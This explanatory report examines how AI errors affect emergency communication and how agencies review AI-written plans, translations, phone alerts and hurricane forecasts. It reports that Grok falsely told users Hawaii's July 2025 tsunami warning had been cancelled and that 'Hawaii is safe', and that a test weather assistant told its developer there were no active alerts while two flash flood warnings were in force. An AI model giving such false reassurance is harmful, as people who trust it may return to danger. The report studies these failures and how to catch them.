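A chatbot can answer each user differently, so a mistake may reach one person and leave no public trace. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, have more than two billion monthly users. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) cites an analysis for the New York Times that found them accurate about 90 percent of the time. That figure covers all kinds of searches, so the error rate in emergencies could be higher or lower. A flaw in a hazard-prediction model can recur wherever the model runs, so agencies that share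 a model may all underestimate the same storm. A single alert system can also misjudge an earthquake for a whole region, as Google's did in Türkiye in 2023.

A county can send a corrected alert within minutes, though people who have already left home may not see it. If a chatbot gives wrong answers, the county doesn't know who received them and can't correct them. Corrections on social media also tend to come late. Beaty (2025), in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications*, notes that engagement with a viral post can fall by half in under two hours, faster than most fact-checking. When a forecast raises a false alarm, officials can cancel it while people are still packing. If the forecast misses a hazard, residents have only the time left before it reaches them, which in a flash flood may be none.

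### Obvious nonsense and plausible mistakes

Obvious nonsense mostly damages public trust in an agency. The Weather Service's wind map of Idaho included a nonexistent town, "Orangeotild". Nobody will drive there, but someone who laughed at the map may take the next forecast less seriously. There is little evidence on how much trust an agency loses this way. Cheng's *Building trust in AI during crises* describes surveys in the United States and Britain in which people trusted crisis messages more when the sender disclosed the use of AI, especially if the message highlighted human oversight. The surveys did not test how a mistake affects that trust.

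Plausible mistakes are more dangerous than obvious ones because nothing prompts the reader to check them. The harm also depends on whether the mistaken message still warns people of danger. The Alabama county's "sting jet" graphic named the wrong kind of wind but still warned of danger. A false statement that a warning has ended can send people back into danger.

### The tsunami warnings of July 2025

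Chatbots made that mistake on 29 July 2025, after a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Pacific coast. The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025), a republished SFGATE article, reports that the authorities issued a tsunami warning for Hawaii at 2:43 p.m. Grok, the chatbot built into the social media site X, posted that the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center had cancelled the warning at 3:23 p.m. because data showed no significant waves. It added, "No impacts occurred – Hawaii is safe."

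In fact the waves did not reach the islands until later in the evening, and the warning stayed active until after 10:30 p.m., when the center downgraded it to an advisory. Anyone who believed Grok could have gone back to the shore before the first wave arrived. Grok repeated the false claim to several users and cited sources incorrectly. Yet four minutes after the 3:23 claim, it correctly told another user that evacuations were under way and the warnings were active.

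Users also complained that Google's AI Overviews gave wrong information about tsunami warnings in Hawaii and elsewhere. One critic, who triggered an overview by adding "+ai" to a search, called the result "dangerously wrong". Google replied that Search updates automatically as new information appears and that it was now showing a dedicated alert to people searching about the tsunami. The wording of Google's errors is less well documented than Grok's.

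The tsunami caused no major damage, so the episode shows that a chatbot can contradict an official warning, but not how many people would act on the chatbot's answer. Chatbots have improved since, but when Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested models including Grok 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it still found misinformation about wars and AI-generated images.

### How often an assistant gives false reassurance

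During a flash flood warning in Tucson, Arizona, a test version of a weather assistant made a similar error, reporting to its developer that there were no active alerts when the Weather Service had issued two. That error led to the first attempt to measure the problem, *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*. For this paper, Fadurudeen (2026) recorded real Weather Service alerts over four days in October 2026 and replayed them to several versions of the assistant, all running on the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6.

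A version of the model given the current weather but no alerts gave false reassurance in 26 of 69 cases, or 38 percent. It described calm conditions or said there was no immediate threat, but never denied outright that an alert existed. When Fadurudeen supplied the alerts' headlines, the false reassurance disappeared. Telling the model to state that it had no access to alerts did not help. It did so in only 12 of 69 responses and gave false reassurance in 31. The increase from 26 could easily be due to chance.

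Supplying alerts did not prevent false alarms. On 32 quiet days, an assistant with access to alerts but only basic instructions reported some level of danger 28 times, though it rated the danger above "minor" only once. Adding one sentence instructing the model to say plainly when there were no alerts and not to invent urgency reduced the 28 to 10. The finished product's full instructions reduced them to zero. The recordings also showed that ten supposed tsunami warnings in the data feed were routine test messages, and the product had no filter to stop it from presenting them as real.

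The study is a pilot. Fadurudeen built the assistant, labelled every response alone, and revised the labelling scheme after a first pass. That revision lowered the finished product's measured rate of false reassurance from 9 percent to zero. The sample contained almost no alerts for tornadoes, hurricanes or wildfires. The difference between the results with and without the alerts is too large for these weaknesses to explain, but the exact percentages may not apply to other assistants.

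### Why most alerts for rare hazards are false

When an agency lowers a model's warning threshold to avoid misses, the number of extra false alarms depends largely on how rare floods are.

Take a place where a flood comes on one day in 1,000, and a detector that catches 90 percent of floods and gives a false alarm on 1 percent of other days. Over 100,000 days there are 100 floods, and the detector catches 90 of them. The other 99,900 days produce 999 false alarms. The share of alerts that are false is therefore

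999 / (999 + 90) ≈ 92 percent.

The detector's false-alarm *rate*, the share of flood-free days on which it sounds, is 1 percent. Its false-alarm *ratio*, the share of alerts with no flood, is 92 percent. A vendor may advertise the rate, but the ratio better reflects what residents experience. Overall accuracy is even less informative, because this detector is right on 99.0 percent of days, while one that never sounded would be right on 99.9 percent.

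Warning systems already in use also have high false-alarm ratios. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports that about 75 percent of US tornado warnings are false alarms and that about 70 percent of confirmed tornadoes have a warning. Better prediction can reduce both false alarms and missed events. *Does the Performance of a Flood Early Warning System Affect Casualties* (Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima, 2025) reports that in Japan, the share of floods that had a warning rose from 80 to 95 percent between 2012 and 2017, while the false-alarm ratio fell from 83 to 59 percent. The improvement followed changes in how the weather agency used rainfall to estimate flood risk.

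### When acting on a warning pays

A high false-alarm ratio can be acceptable. Suppose that protecting a district costs $1 million and prevents a $20 million loss if a flood comes. If the probability of a flood is *p*, protection saves *p* × $20 million on average, which exceeds the $1 million cost whenever *p* is above 1/20, or 5 percent. This threshold is the cost-loss ratio.

An agency that faced 100 separate flood risks of 10 percent each would spend $100 million on protection and prevent about ten losses worth $200 million in total. All 100 of its warnings would have been justified, even though no flood would follow about 90 of them.

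By this standard, even the detector with 92 percent false alerts is worth acting on, because a flood follows about 8 percent of its alerts. A different threshold might still be better for the agency. The table compares three hypothetical settings over 100,000 days. Net savings are the losses prevented minus the cost of acting on every alert.

| Setting | Floods caught | Floods missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are false | Net saving if a flood costs $20 million | Net saving if a flood costs $100 million |
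|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 70 | 30 | 200 | 74% | $1.1 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Middle threshold | 90 | 10 | 999 | 92% | $0.7 billion | $7.9 billion |
| Low threshold | 99 | 1 | 4,995 | 98% | −$3.1 billion | $4.8 billion |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle adds 819 alerts, which cost $819 million, and catches 20 more floods. If each flood costs $20 million, catching those 20 is worth only $400 million, so the extra alerts lose money even though acting on the average alert still saves money. If each flood costs $100 million, catching them is worth $2 billion, and the middle threshold is the better choice.

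The calculation assumes that protection works every time and that the probabilities are well calibrated. A model that underestimates extremes might put a real 10 percent risk at 3 percent, and an agency that followed the rule would do nothing. Many harms are also hard to express in money. No disaster followed Hawaii's tsunami warning of July 2025, but SAN's *Officials, experts grapple with how to improve tsunami warning issues in July* describes Hilo residents who were frustrated by traffic bottlenecks during the evacuation and feared that a future disaster would trap them.

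People's cost-loss ratios differ as well. Moving a car uphill takes very little effort, so its owner should act on even a very small risk of flooding, while evacuating a nursing home can itself harm frail residents. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) points out that a forecaster who issues a yes-or-no warning implicitly assumes a cost-loss ratio for everyone who receives it. With a probabilistic forecast, the people who will bear the consequences can make that judgement themselves.

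Roulston and Smith also change the standard calculation by assuming that fewer people comply as false alarms increase. The best threshold can then be higher than the cost-loss ratio, because some warnings that would be worth issuing on their own reduce the response to later ones. Whether an agency should raise its threshold for this reason depends on how people react to false alarms.

### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

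The "cry wolf" effect is the idea that false alarms make people less likely to respond to later warnings. Casualty records give the best reason to take it seriously. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) examined US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher false-alarm ratios. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio, a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12 to 29 percent more deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries.

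Kotani and colleagues found a similar pattern in 127 municipalities hit by Japan's 2018 floods, where higher false-alarm ratios were associated with more deaths, injuries and property losses. This evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests, because the ratios were available only by prefecture. The 127 municipalities were in four prefectures and so shared just four values, and any other difference between the prefectures could explain the result. The ratios also came from the 2018 floods themselves, so the researchers had to assume that earlier warnings had been equally accurate.

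In the Japanese data, more misses were associated with fewer injuries and were not associated with more deaths. Kotani and colleagues suggest that people who have lived through a flood that came without warning may take later warnings more seriously. The study did not count the harm done by the earlier floods, so its results do not justify tolerating misses.

Neither study observed whether anyone ignored a warning. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 residents after 17 severe-weather events, within about a month of each, and asked what they had done. They estimated that where a county's false-alarm ratio was 10 percentage points higher, residents' odds of taking any protective action were about 18 percent lower. Only 11 percent of the households sampled took part, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution.

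Lim and colleagues found no such effect when they compared a 2016 online survey of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States with county records. A county's false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people reported having acted on a warning. However, those counties' ratios averaged about 87 percent, and roughly 30 percent of participants lived where every recent tornado warning had been false. With so few counties with reliable warnings, the survey may have missed a real effect.

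Both surveys found that residents do not know how often local warnings are false. Lim and colleagues' participants guessed 39 percent on average. In Trainor and colleagues' interviews, 65 percent rated the frequency of false alarms at one or two out of ten, although more than half of warnings were false in most of their counties. This may be partly because people define the term differently. About 41 percent described a false alarm as a reasonable warning that did not come true, while 35 percent described it as a warning issued without good cause.

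If residents do not notice the actual ratio, their impression of it might matter more, but the evidence on this conflicts too. In *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 997 residents of Kyushu, a region of Japan with frequent flood warnings. Those who thought false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate, though the effect was weaker among people who felt positive emotions, such as relief, about false alarms. *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions*, a survey of 419 residents of Chiba after a 2023 tropical storm, found no significant effect on any protective action. Lim and colleagues found that Americans who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to report taking shelter.

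Experiments can separate the effect of false alarms from other differences between places. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had participants decide over many simulated nights whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a program that was often wrong. Very high and very low false-alarm rates both led to worse decisions, but a slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing improved compliance and decisions. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, another experiment, also found that people acted more effectively when given probabilities than when given recommendations alone, and that combining the two kept most of the benefit of each. Deciding whether to salt simulated roads is much less frightening than facing a tornado, so these results are better evidence about how to word a warning than about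 how many people will flee.

Frequent warnings may also change how people interpret the absence of a warning. Kotani and colleagues describe an experiment by Oikawa and Katada (2016) in which frequent evacuation advisories increased evacuation at first, but the benefit faded and participants began to treat the absence of an advisory as a reason to stay. A missed flood could therefore be more dangerous where people are used to frequent warnings.

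In *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026), researchers at Victoria University of Wellington conclude that false alarms generally do not reduce people's response if the basis for the warning is well understood. This condition may explain some of the exceptions. In Carnation, Washington, a dam-failure siren repeatedly sounded when there was no emergency, and a resident told Nautilus that they would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. A forecaster can explain that a storm weakened or turned away, but a malfunctioning siren gives people no reason to think the next alarm will be more reliable.

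The cry wolf effect probably occurs in some places, but the evidence is too inconsistent to predict its size in a particular county. An agency therefore has a reason to avoid needless alerts, particularly unexplained ones, but not to withhold a warning whose benefits clearly outweigh its downsides.

### Evidence of harm from AI errors

None of these studies tested warnings that people knew came from an AI system. Residents might forgive a machine's false alarms less readily than a forecaster's, or they might not care whether the prediction came from a machine or a person. The findings on tornado and flood warnings are the best available evidence, but only indirect.

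There is even less evidence on harmful text. Fadurudeen measured what an assistant wrote, but not what people did after reading it. Nobody has established how many people in Hawaii saw Grok's claim, or whether any of them turned back. To attribute an injury to a chatbot, an investigator would need to know what the person read, what they did next and what they would have done otherwise. This is hard to find out because chatbot conversations are usually private, and people in an emergency consult several sources at once. Harm from forecasts is also hard to attribute, because a forecaster may combine an AI model with physics-based ones, and a late evacuation order may contribute more to a bad outcome than the prediction does.

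The lack of confirmed injuries is therefore weak evidence that AI errors are harmless. Researchers could learn more by interviewing residents within weeks of a disaster, as Trainor and colleagues did, and also asking whether they consulted a chatbot, what answer they got and whether they acted on it.

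## How agencies review text written by language models

Investigators can rarely trace the harm a false sentence does once the public has read it, so agencies need to catch errors before publication. How they check the text depends largely on how much time they have. A county that drafts a disaster plan with a language model can spend months checking it. The National Weather Service publishes machine translations of its warnings almost immediately, without having someone read every one first. An official who drafts a phone alert with a chatbot has perhaps a few minutes to check it.

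### Drafting hazard mitigation plans

A hazard mitigation plan lists the hazards that threaten a community and the projects that would reduce the damage, such as raising a road or buying out houses that flood repeatedly. Local governments need a FEMA-approved plan to receive certain federal grants. Two of these grant programmes allocated more than $3 billion in fiscal year 2023, according to FEMA's *Planning Assistant for Resilient Communities (PARC) Pilot Project*, an undated fact sheet. FEMA started the PARC pilot to test whether generative AI could make the plans easier to write.

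The pilot was one of three in the Department of Homeland Security's AI roadmap. FEMA chose Region II (New York, New Jersey, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands) and Region VI (Texas and four neighbouring states) because their communities differ widely and were at different stages of planning. Under the design, local planners draft parts of a plan with PARC and other approved tools, using public FEMA documents, existing mitigation plans, and local demographic and environmental data. They also take online training on how to write prompts and what the tools can't do.

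FEMA promises data checks, regular audits and "human-in-the-loop processes" for oversight. It does not specify who checks a draft, which sources they check it against or what record they keep. The fact sheet gives no error rates or other results, so it is evidence of what FEMA intended, not of how well the checks worked.

The ordinary approval process for local hazard mitigation plans applies no matter who or what wrote the draft. Federal rules require the community to let the public comment before the plan is final. The state's hazard mitigation officer reviews the plan and then a FEMA regional office does, aiming to finish within 45 days. FEMA's reviewers fill in a checklist that shows where the plan meets each requirement. The local governing body, such as a county board, must formally adopt the plan.

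A checklist helps reviewers find omissions, but it is less useful for catching invented or borrowed details. Suppose a model drafts a county's plan by drawing on other counties' plans, and describes a levee that the county doesn't have. The plan still contains a passage on flood protection, so a reviewer in the regional office may tick that box. A local engineer or a resident at the public meeting is more likely to notice the error.

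### How forecasters trained the Weather Service's translator

The Weather Service has long warned the public almost entirely in English, although nearly 69 million US residents speak another language at home (Yoksoulian, 2026, *Researchers advance first-of-its-kind AI tool for translating life-saving weather warnings*). About 26 million people have a limited ability to understand English, according to *Weather Safety* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Bilingual forecasters used to do the little translation there was. The office in San Juan, Puerto Rico, has worked in two languages since the 1960s, and volunteer teams elsewhere began translating in 2014, on top of their other duties.

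*From Binary to Bilingual* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI programme that the Weather Service set up in 2021 to take over some of this work. Staff of the Weather Service and of LILT, which supplies the software, helped write the paper, so they are assessing their own product.

In a nine-month pilot, San Juan's forecasters used the software on three kinds of hurricane bulletin. The model had learned from pairs of English and Spanish bulletins from the 2017 to 2020 seasons. It proposed a Spanish sentence for a forecaster to correct. After each correction, the model revised the rest of the sentence. A second reviewer then marked the sentence as reviewed, and the software stored it. When the same English sentence came up again, the software inserted the stored translation, so forecasters could concentrate on new sentences.

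The finished bulletin went back to the Weather Service's own system, where forecasters had one hour to make further changes. The system then published it automatically, even if nobody had looked at it again, so this last step was supervision rather than approval. The risk was modest because a forecaster had already worked through the text.

| Bulletin | Time without the software | Time in 2022 | Time in 2023 | Score before training (estimated) | Score in 2022 | Score in 2023 |
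|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical Weather Outlook | 10–30 minutes | 2–5 minutes | 2–3 minutes | 65% | 95% | 99% |
| Public advisory on a storm | 45–60 minutes | 10–15 minutes | 5–7 minutes | 65% | 95% | 99% |

LILT's scores measure how closely the model's word suggestions matched the human editor's final text. The model made those suggestions with the editor's earlier corrections already in the sentence. Without those corrections, it could make a mistake early in a sentence and continue in the wrong direction. LILT does not calculate the score for translations that the model produces alone, so readers cannot reliably judge the quality of those translations from the 99 percent figure.

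Before building a Spanish model for the whole country, LILT's linguists also checked about 44,000 human-translated sentences from San Juan and removed more than 9,000 instances of inconsistent phrasing, outdated terms and similar problems, many of which came from minor human errors. Its terminologists looked for words that only some Spanish speakers know. San Juan's forecasters had traditionally written *tronada* for "thunderstorm", but Cubans and Mexicans did not recognise the word, so the national model uses *tormenta* or *tormenta eléctrica*.

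Translators and bilingual forecasters continue to correct a selection of bulletins from different seasons, regions and hazards, which gives the models new examples. Most of the human review in this programme therefore improves future translations rather than stopping bad ones before they go out.

### Translations that go out unread

Correcting a warning sentence by sentence takes too long when a tornado is approaching, and some offices have no bilingual staff. Once an office issues an urgent warning in English, the National Weather Service sends the text straight to the model, which reuses stored sentences where it can and translates the rest. The translation appears in near real time, according to the agency's *About NWS Product Translations*, and MeriTalk reports that translating takes about one minute.

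In 2024 the National Hurricane Center switched its existing Spanish hurricane bulletins for the Atlantic to AI translation and added several new ones as an experiment (National Hurricane Center, 2024). When the National Weather Service extended the Spanish bulletins to the central Pacific, it announced that it "will not review every product's translation prior to issuance". It is asking for feedback on the experiment until 30 November 2027.

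Each translation carries a disclaimer that it may contain omissions and errors, and that the English text is "always the authorized version". A forecaster who issues a warning therefore vouches only for the English. Someone who needs the translation can't check it against the English. The National Weather Service's *Experimental NWS Translation Website* (2025) explains that both versions appear on the same page, which helps a bilingual relative or journalist more than a reader who knows only Samoan.

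### How the Weather Service checks translations by machine

LILT did not provide a score for the automatic translations, so the agency had to build its own test. It relies mainly on back-translation, in which a second model, without the weather training, translates the text back into English and software compares the result with the original. Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the National Weather Service Artificial Intelligence Language Translation Program* that every translation now goes through this form of audit. A dashboard flags gaps in meaning and shows which languages and types of bulletin need more training.

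A short example from the 2025 paper shows how hard the results can be to interpret. The phrase was "Tropical Weather Outlook".

| | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred human translation | *Perspectiva sobre las Condiciones del Tiempo en el Trópico* | *Aperçu des conditions météorologiques tropicales* |
| Machine translation | Identical to the human one | *Prévisions météorologiques tropicales* |
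| Back in English | "Perspective on Weather Conditions in the Tropics" | "Tropical weather forecast" |
| Similarity of meaning (COMET, 0 to 1) | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Edits needed per 100 words of the original (lower is better) | 200 | 33 |

The model's Spanish matched the preferred translation exactly, yet it scored worse than the French, which had turned an outlook into a forecast. The Spanish version is longer and more literal when translated back into English, and the software penalises the difference. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues chose the phrase to illustrate the measures, some of which work badly on very short texts, so the example does not show how accurate the translations are overall. It does show why someone who reads the language should look closely at a translation whether its score is low or high.

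Back-translation can also hide an error. *Tronada* would probably be translated back as "thunderstorm" and score well, even though many Spanish speakers in the United States would not understand it. Readers can report such problems by clicking a thumbs-down icon beside the translation, and a human reviewer then corrects it. But readers are unlikely to notice an omission because, as Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues point out, a translation with a sentence missing may still read fluently.

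Third-party software can introduce errors into a text after an agency publishes it. During Hurricane Beryl in 2024, the Hurricane Center posted a correct Spanish message on Facebook. Facebook's automatic translator rendered *marejada ciclónica* (storm surge) as "cyclonic dizziness" for English-speaking users, which amused some and alarmed others. No review before publication could have caught the error, because the translator introduced it afterward.

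### The 2025 interruption

Nextgov's *National Weather Service's AI translation project lacks long-term plan, watchdog says* (2026) reports that the Weather Service's contract with LILT expired in March 2025 and that translation stopped until the agency signed a new one about three weeks later. According to Eos (2025), the agency announced on 24 April that it had reinstated the contract and expected translations to resume by 28 April.

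Offices that had given up their old methods had no backup. Truthdig's *If You Don't Speak English, You Will No Longer Be Warned* describes an internal memo showing that the agency had stopped radio translations in its southern region, home to 77 million people, and did not plan to return to its previous method. Spanish speakers there lost translated forecasts and warnings on the radio. Accuracy scores for automated translation do not measure this harm, which affects everyone who relies on the service rather than only the readers misled by a bad translation.

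The new contract also cut annual funding from about $1 million to $600,000, and officials told GAO that they had limited ability to update and improve the models, Nextgov reports. They could not start on new languages before April 2026. Coverage has nevertheless grown. GAO counted five languages in its January 2026 report, while Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues describe 31 offices that deliver warnings in up to 12 languages.

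GAO found that the Weather Service had set no measurable performance goals for the project. The Weather Service therefore has a dashboard of scores but no published standard for when translations into a language are good enough to release without human review. GAO recommended a new plan with measurable goals, and the agency's parent organisation agreed to write one.

### What goes into a phone alert

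A phone alert is limited to 90 or 360 characters, depending on the phone and network, which leaves little room for error or explanation. Radio and television alerts can have up to 1,800 characters, or two minutes of audio, according to Guidehouse's *Harnessing AI with emergency alerts and warnings*. Creative Good's *Disaster alerts reveal a better way to design tech* reports that Jeannette Sutton, who studies warnings at the University at Albany, thinks a good alert gives its source, the hazard, the location, the consequences, the protective action and the time. Sutton adds that emergency managers too often have to write all this in a blank text box.

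*Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI*, by Snair, Miller and Erwin, gives an example of what can result. A simulated county announces an ammonia leak after a train derailment and orders that "all persons in ERZ must initiate SIP protocols immediately". ERZ is the zone around the leak, and SIP means "shelter in place", or stay indoors. The full message has most of the elements on Sutton's list, but few residents would understand it. At about 370 characters, it is also slightly too long even for the longer type of phone alert.

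A language model can easily write an emergency alert in plain words. With a 90-character limit, the alert might read: "Ammonia leak N of Hwy 54, W of I-49. Go inside now, shut windows. Do not drive away." That takes 84 characters, which leaves no room for the sender or the time. Shortening an alert always means leaving something out, and the model does this before anyone reviews the draft. If it had left out the last sentence instead, some residents might have driven into the gas. The reviewer should therefore start from the facts of the incident and look for each one in the text, because a reader can't tell what is missing from a draft that reads smoothly.

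Templates leave alert writers with fewer choices to make. In 2021 FEMA hired Sutton's team to create the Message Design Dashboard, according to the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin's *Local officials have a powerful tool to warn residents of emergencies* (2025). The dashboard takes writers through a series of prompts covering the content that social scientists have found most effective at getting people to act without delay. The consultancy Guidehouse tried a similar approach with a language model, giving it a list of required elements, examples of alerts at each length and strict instructions to stay within the length limits. Guidehouse's prompts also checked for incomplete information.

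Software can count characters perfectly, so reviewers don't need to. It is much harder to check automatically whether a draft is misleading. When Fadurudeen tested a weather assistant for false reassurance, a program that searched the responses for certain wording missed 53 of the 57 cases that a person had found by reading them. Its results also led to the wrong conclusion about whether telling the model to admit its blind spot made it safer. A county that screens drafts by searching for dangerous phrases could therefore miss a dangerous draft.

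### Who signs an alert

In a county, the authorised sender approves the alert by sending it, and nobody checks the text against the forecast afterwards. In a small office, the sender may also have written the prompt, and so may miss the same mistaken assumption in both the prompt and the draft. A second reader would help, even by phone from a neighbouring county, provided they can see the forecast as well as the draft.

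The wording of a sent alert stays on record, and GAO was able to analyse FEMA's data on phone alerts from 2019 to 2024. But the model's first draft, the prompt and the reviewer's changes are lost unless the county saves them. Without them, an investigator who finds a wrong road name in an alert can't tell whether the model invented it, the employee typed it or the reviewer introduced it while shortening the text.

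Counties have the most to gain from a language model in translation, but they are also least able to check the output there. The Weather Service sends all its phone alerts in English and Spanish, but GAO found that state and local authorities, whose alerts are the ones that may contain evacuation orders, sent most of theirs in English only. The Weather Service does not use its AI translator for phone alerts, because carriers support only some of the characters that Spanish needs. Nextgov reports that the agency worked with FEMA and the Federal Communications Commission on Spanish templates that avoid the unsupported characters. A county employee who pastes an evacuation order into a chatbot gets a translation without the safeguard of either the Weather Service's trained model or a template that a Spanish speaker has checked.

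### Do AI-written messages work better?

The best test of an alert is whether people do the right thing after reading it, but the evidence so far falls well short of showing this. Researchers at the University of Texas ran AI-written and human-written advertisements about emergency preparedness on Facebook in February 2025, when Austin was at risk of a freeze. *AI to the rescue?*, in the university's magazine Texas Connect, reports that the AI versions caused more concern and often seemed more credible, while the human versions made people feel safer.

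Lucy Atkinson, one of the researchers, argues that making people feel safe could be a drawback because they may not prepare. That is plausible for an advertisement about winter supplies, but a more worrying message is not necessarily better in an actual emergency, when people need to know exactly what to do. A wrong instruction in a worrying tone would be worse than a correct but dull one. The article gives no figures for the size of the differences in how people responded to the messages, and the study did not compare the messages' accuracy. If AI-written text seems more credible, its errors may also be more persuasive, which is a reason to review it more closely.

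The Texas team is building a multilingual chatbot for emergencies, which the city could adopt if it approves the result. The researchers trained the system by translating messages into English and back, but it has had persistent trouble translating regional variations and words that have no English equivalent.

### Bans and unsanctioned use

Most agencies ban generative AI, as Bittle describes, which is a simpler rule than any of these procedures. The evidence that staff use chatbots anyway comes from individual accounts rather than a count, and staff have an obvious reason not to admit it in a survey.

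Employees may be tempted to use a chatbot despite a ban because it offers quick help with a task that many find difficult. A ban probably prevents some use, particularly by cautious employees and in offices that monitor their computers, but the remaining use gets no review designed for it. An employee who isn't supposed to use a chatbot can't save the prompt in the incident file or ask a colleague to look for hallucinations. The office can't choose a model with a low error rate, connect it to the official forecast or test it on past alerts. A supervisor who believes that a colleague wrote the text from the forecast may approve it after checking the tone and spelling but not the facts.

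The Weather Service's map of invented Idaho towns showed a weakness of permissive rules. After the mistake, the agency told Mellen that it would carefully evaluate the results wherever it uses AI and stop using it where it is not effective. The statement did not announce a new check, such as requiring someone to compare the labels with a real map.

The same agency had spent years on its translation programme, with professional linguists, a disclaimer and a dashboard. Looking only at an agency's formal AI projects may therefore miss its riskiest uses, which can be small jobs that nobody thought of as a project, such as making a background map. A narrower rule could handle these jobs better than a ban. For example, an office could allow AI drafts for internal work, require a named second reader for anything public, and forbid generated maps.

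### Weeks for a plan, minutes for an alert

The four kinds of text differ in more than the time available.

| | Mitigation plan | Hurricane bulletin in the San Juan pilot | Automatic translation of a warning | County phone alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who checks it** | Local staff, the public, the state and FEMA | A bilingual forecaster and a second reviewer | Software; people look at flagged problems | The sender, perhaps with a colleague |
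| **Against what** | Local records and FEMA's requirements | The English bulletin | The English, by back-translation | The forecast, a map and the decisions taken |
| **Time before release** | Weeks or months | Minutes of editing, then up to an hour | None for a person | Minutes |
| **Who signs** | The local governing body, with FEMA's approval | Nobody has to; it goes out after the hour | A forecaster, for the English only | The authorised sender |
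| **What remains on record** | The plan and FEMA's checklist | Reviewed sentences | Sentence pairs, scores and ratings | The sent text |

More time to review a document does not guarantee a closer check. If a mitigation plan contains 3,000 verifiable statements and each takes two minutes to check, one person would need 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks, to check them all. A phone alert might contain six facts, which a duty officer with the forecast and a map already open could check in two minutes. If the officer has practised and nobody interrupts, the alert may well get the more thorough review.

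Reviewers can save time by checking a random sample of statements. If 2 percent of a plan's 3,000 statements are wrong, a sample of 100 has about an 87 percent chance of including at least one error (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Finding one is a good reason to send the draft back. But the sample would contain only about two of the 60 errors, so reviewers still need to check every statement used to decide where money goes, such as flood depths and the list of buildings at risk.

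The consequences of a missed error also differ between plans and alerts. If an engineer spots a mistake in a plan a year later, the county can amend it, provided there has been no flood or grant application in the meantime. The county can correct an alert too, but some residents will already have acted on the first version.

Templates let agencies review part of an alert before a disaster. According to GAO, wireless carriers will have to support template alerts in English and 14 other languages from 2028. But templates can't cover every situation. If the only bridge out of a neighborhood closes during a flood, someone will have to write the warning on the spot, and someone who reads Vietnamese will have to check the translation.

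## How agencies review hazard predictions

A duty officer can check a phone alert against the official forecast. The forecaster who writes that forecast has no such reference, and can only compare a model's prediction with current observations, other models' predictions and the model's past errors.

Comparing a forecast with observations, other models, or past storms cannot establish for certain whether it is right. Observations test only the part of a forecast whose time has passed. If a flood model predicted that a river would reach 14 feet by 8 p.m. and the gauge reads 16 feet at that time, the forecast was too low, but the river could crest higher than predicted or just earlier. Other models may share the error, and a bias that appeared in past storms may be absent from this one.

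### How the Hurricane Center writes a forecast

The US National Hurricane Center, part of the National Weather Service, makes all three comparisons every six hours while a storm is active. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett explains that the Center and its partners also tested AI models before using them for any operational decision. Forecasters began to consult the models during the 2025 season as they gained experience with them. The models included one that the Center developed with Google DeepMind and global systems from the American and European weather agencies.

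Forecasters can use a model's output only if it arrives before their deadline. For example, when the Center opens a forecast cycle at 12:00 UTC, it publishes its forecast at 15:00, but the main American physics-based model does not finish its 12:00 run until about 16:00. Forecasters therefore use the 6:00 run, which software corrects with the latest observations. If that run put the storm's 12:00 position 20 miles too far west, the software shifts the predicted track east to match. AI models run much faster, but Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) report in *Forecast Verification Report* that some were not consistently available in time for routine use in 2025, the first year the Center used AI models in live operations.

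The forecaster looks at individual models and consensus aids, which combine the forecasts of several models. The simplest aids average the forecasts, while others give more weight to models that have done well before and correct for each model's usual biases. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) describes these corrected aids as the guidance forecasters rely on most. The forecaster then writes the official forecast, which gives the storm's position and maximum wind at eight points in time over the next five days.

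An AI model's output never becomes the official forecast by default. The forecaster has to reach a judgement to produce the forecast, not just approve the model's output. That judgement may not improve on the best model. By early September 2026, DeepMind's model was more accurate than the official track forecasts, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

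After the season, the Center compares the official forecasts and the models with a reconstruction of each storm's path and strength, and publishes the errors. Forecasters can't know how wrong a current forecast is, so the Center uses past errors in its official forecasts to draw the cone on its public maps, which shows how large such errors usually are. In 2026 the Atlantic cone has a radius of 62 nautical miles two days ahead, because two-thirds of the official two-day forecasts from the previous five years fell within that distance of the storm.

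Hogsett is wary of judging a model by one storm. In October 2025, AI models identified the likely track and strength of Hurricane Melissa early, but physics-based models did better in other cases.

### When the models disagree

Disagreement between models can show forecasters where they need more data. In late September 2025, long-range forecasts split into two groups over the path of the storm that became Imelda, which was close enough to Hurricane Humberto that the two could have affected each other. Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* describes the Center's response, in which a reconnaissance jet flew around both storms on the same flight to collect more observations for the models. Nobody had used this tactic before. The early official forecasts never predicted a landfall, but they placed Imelda closer to the southeastern United States than it came.

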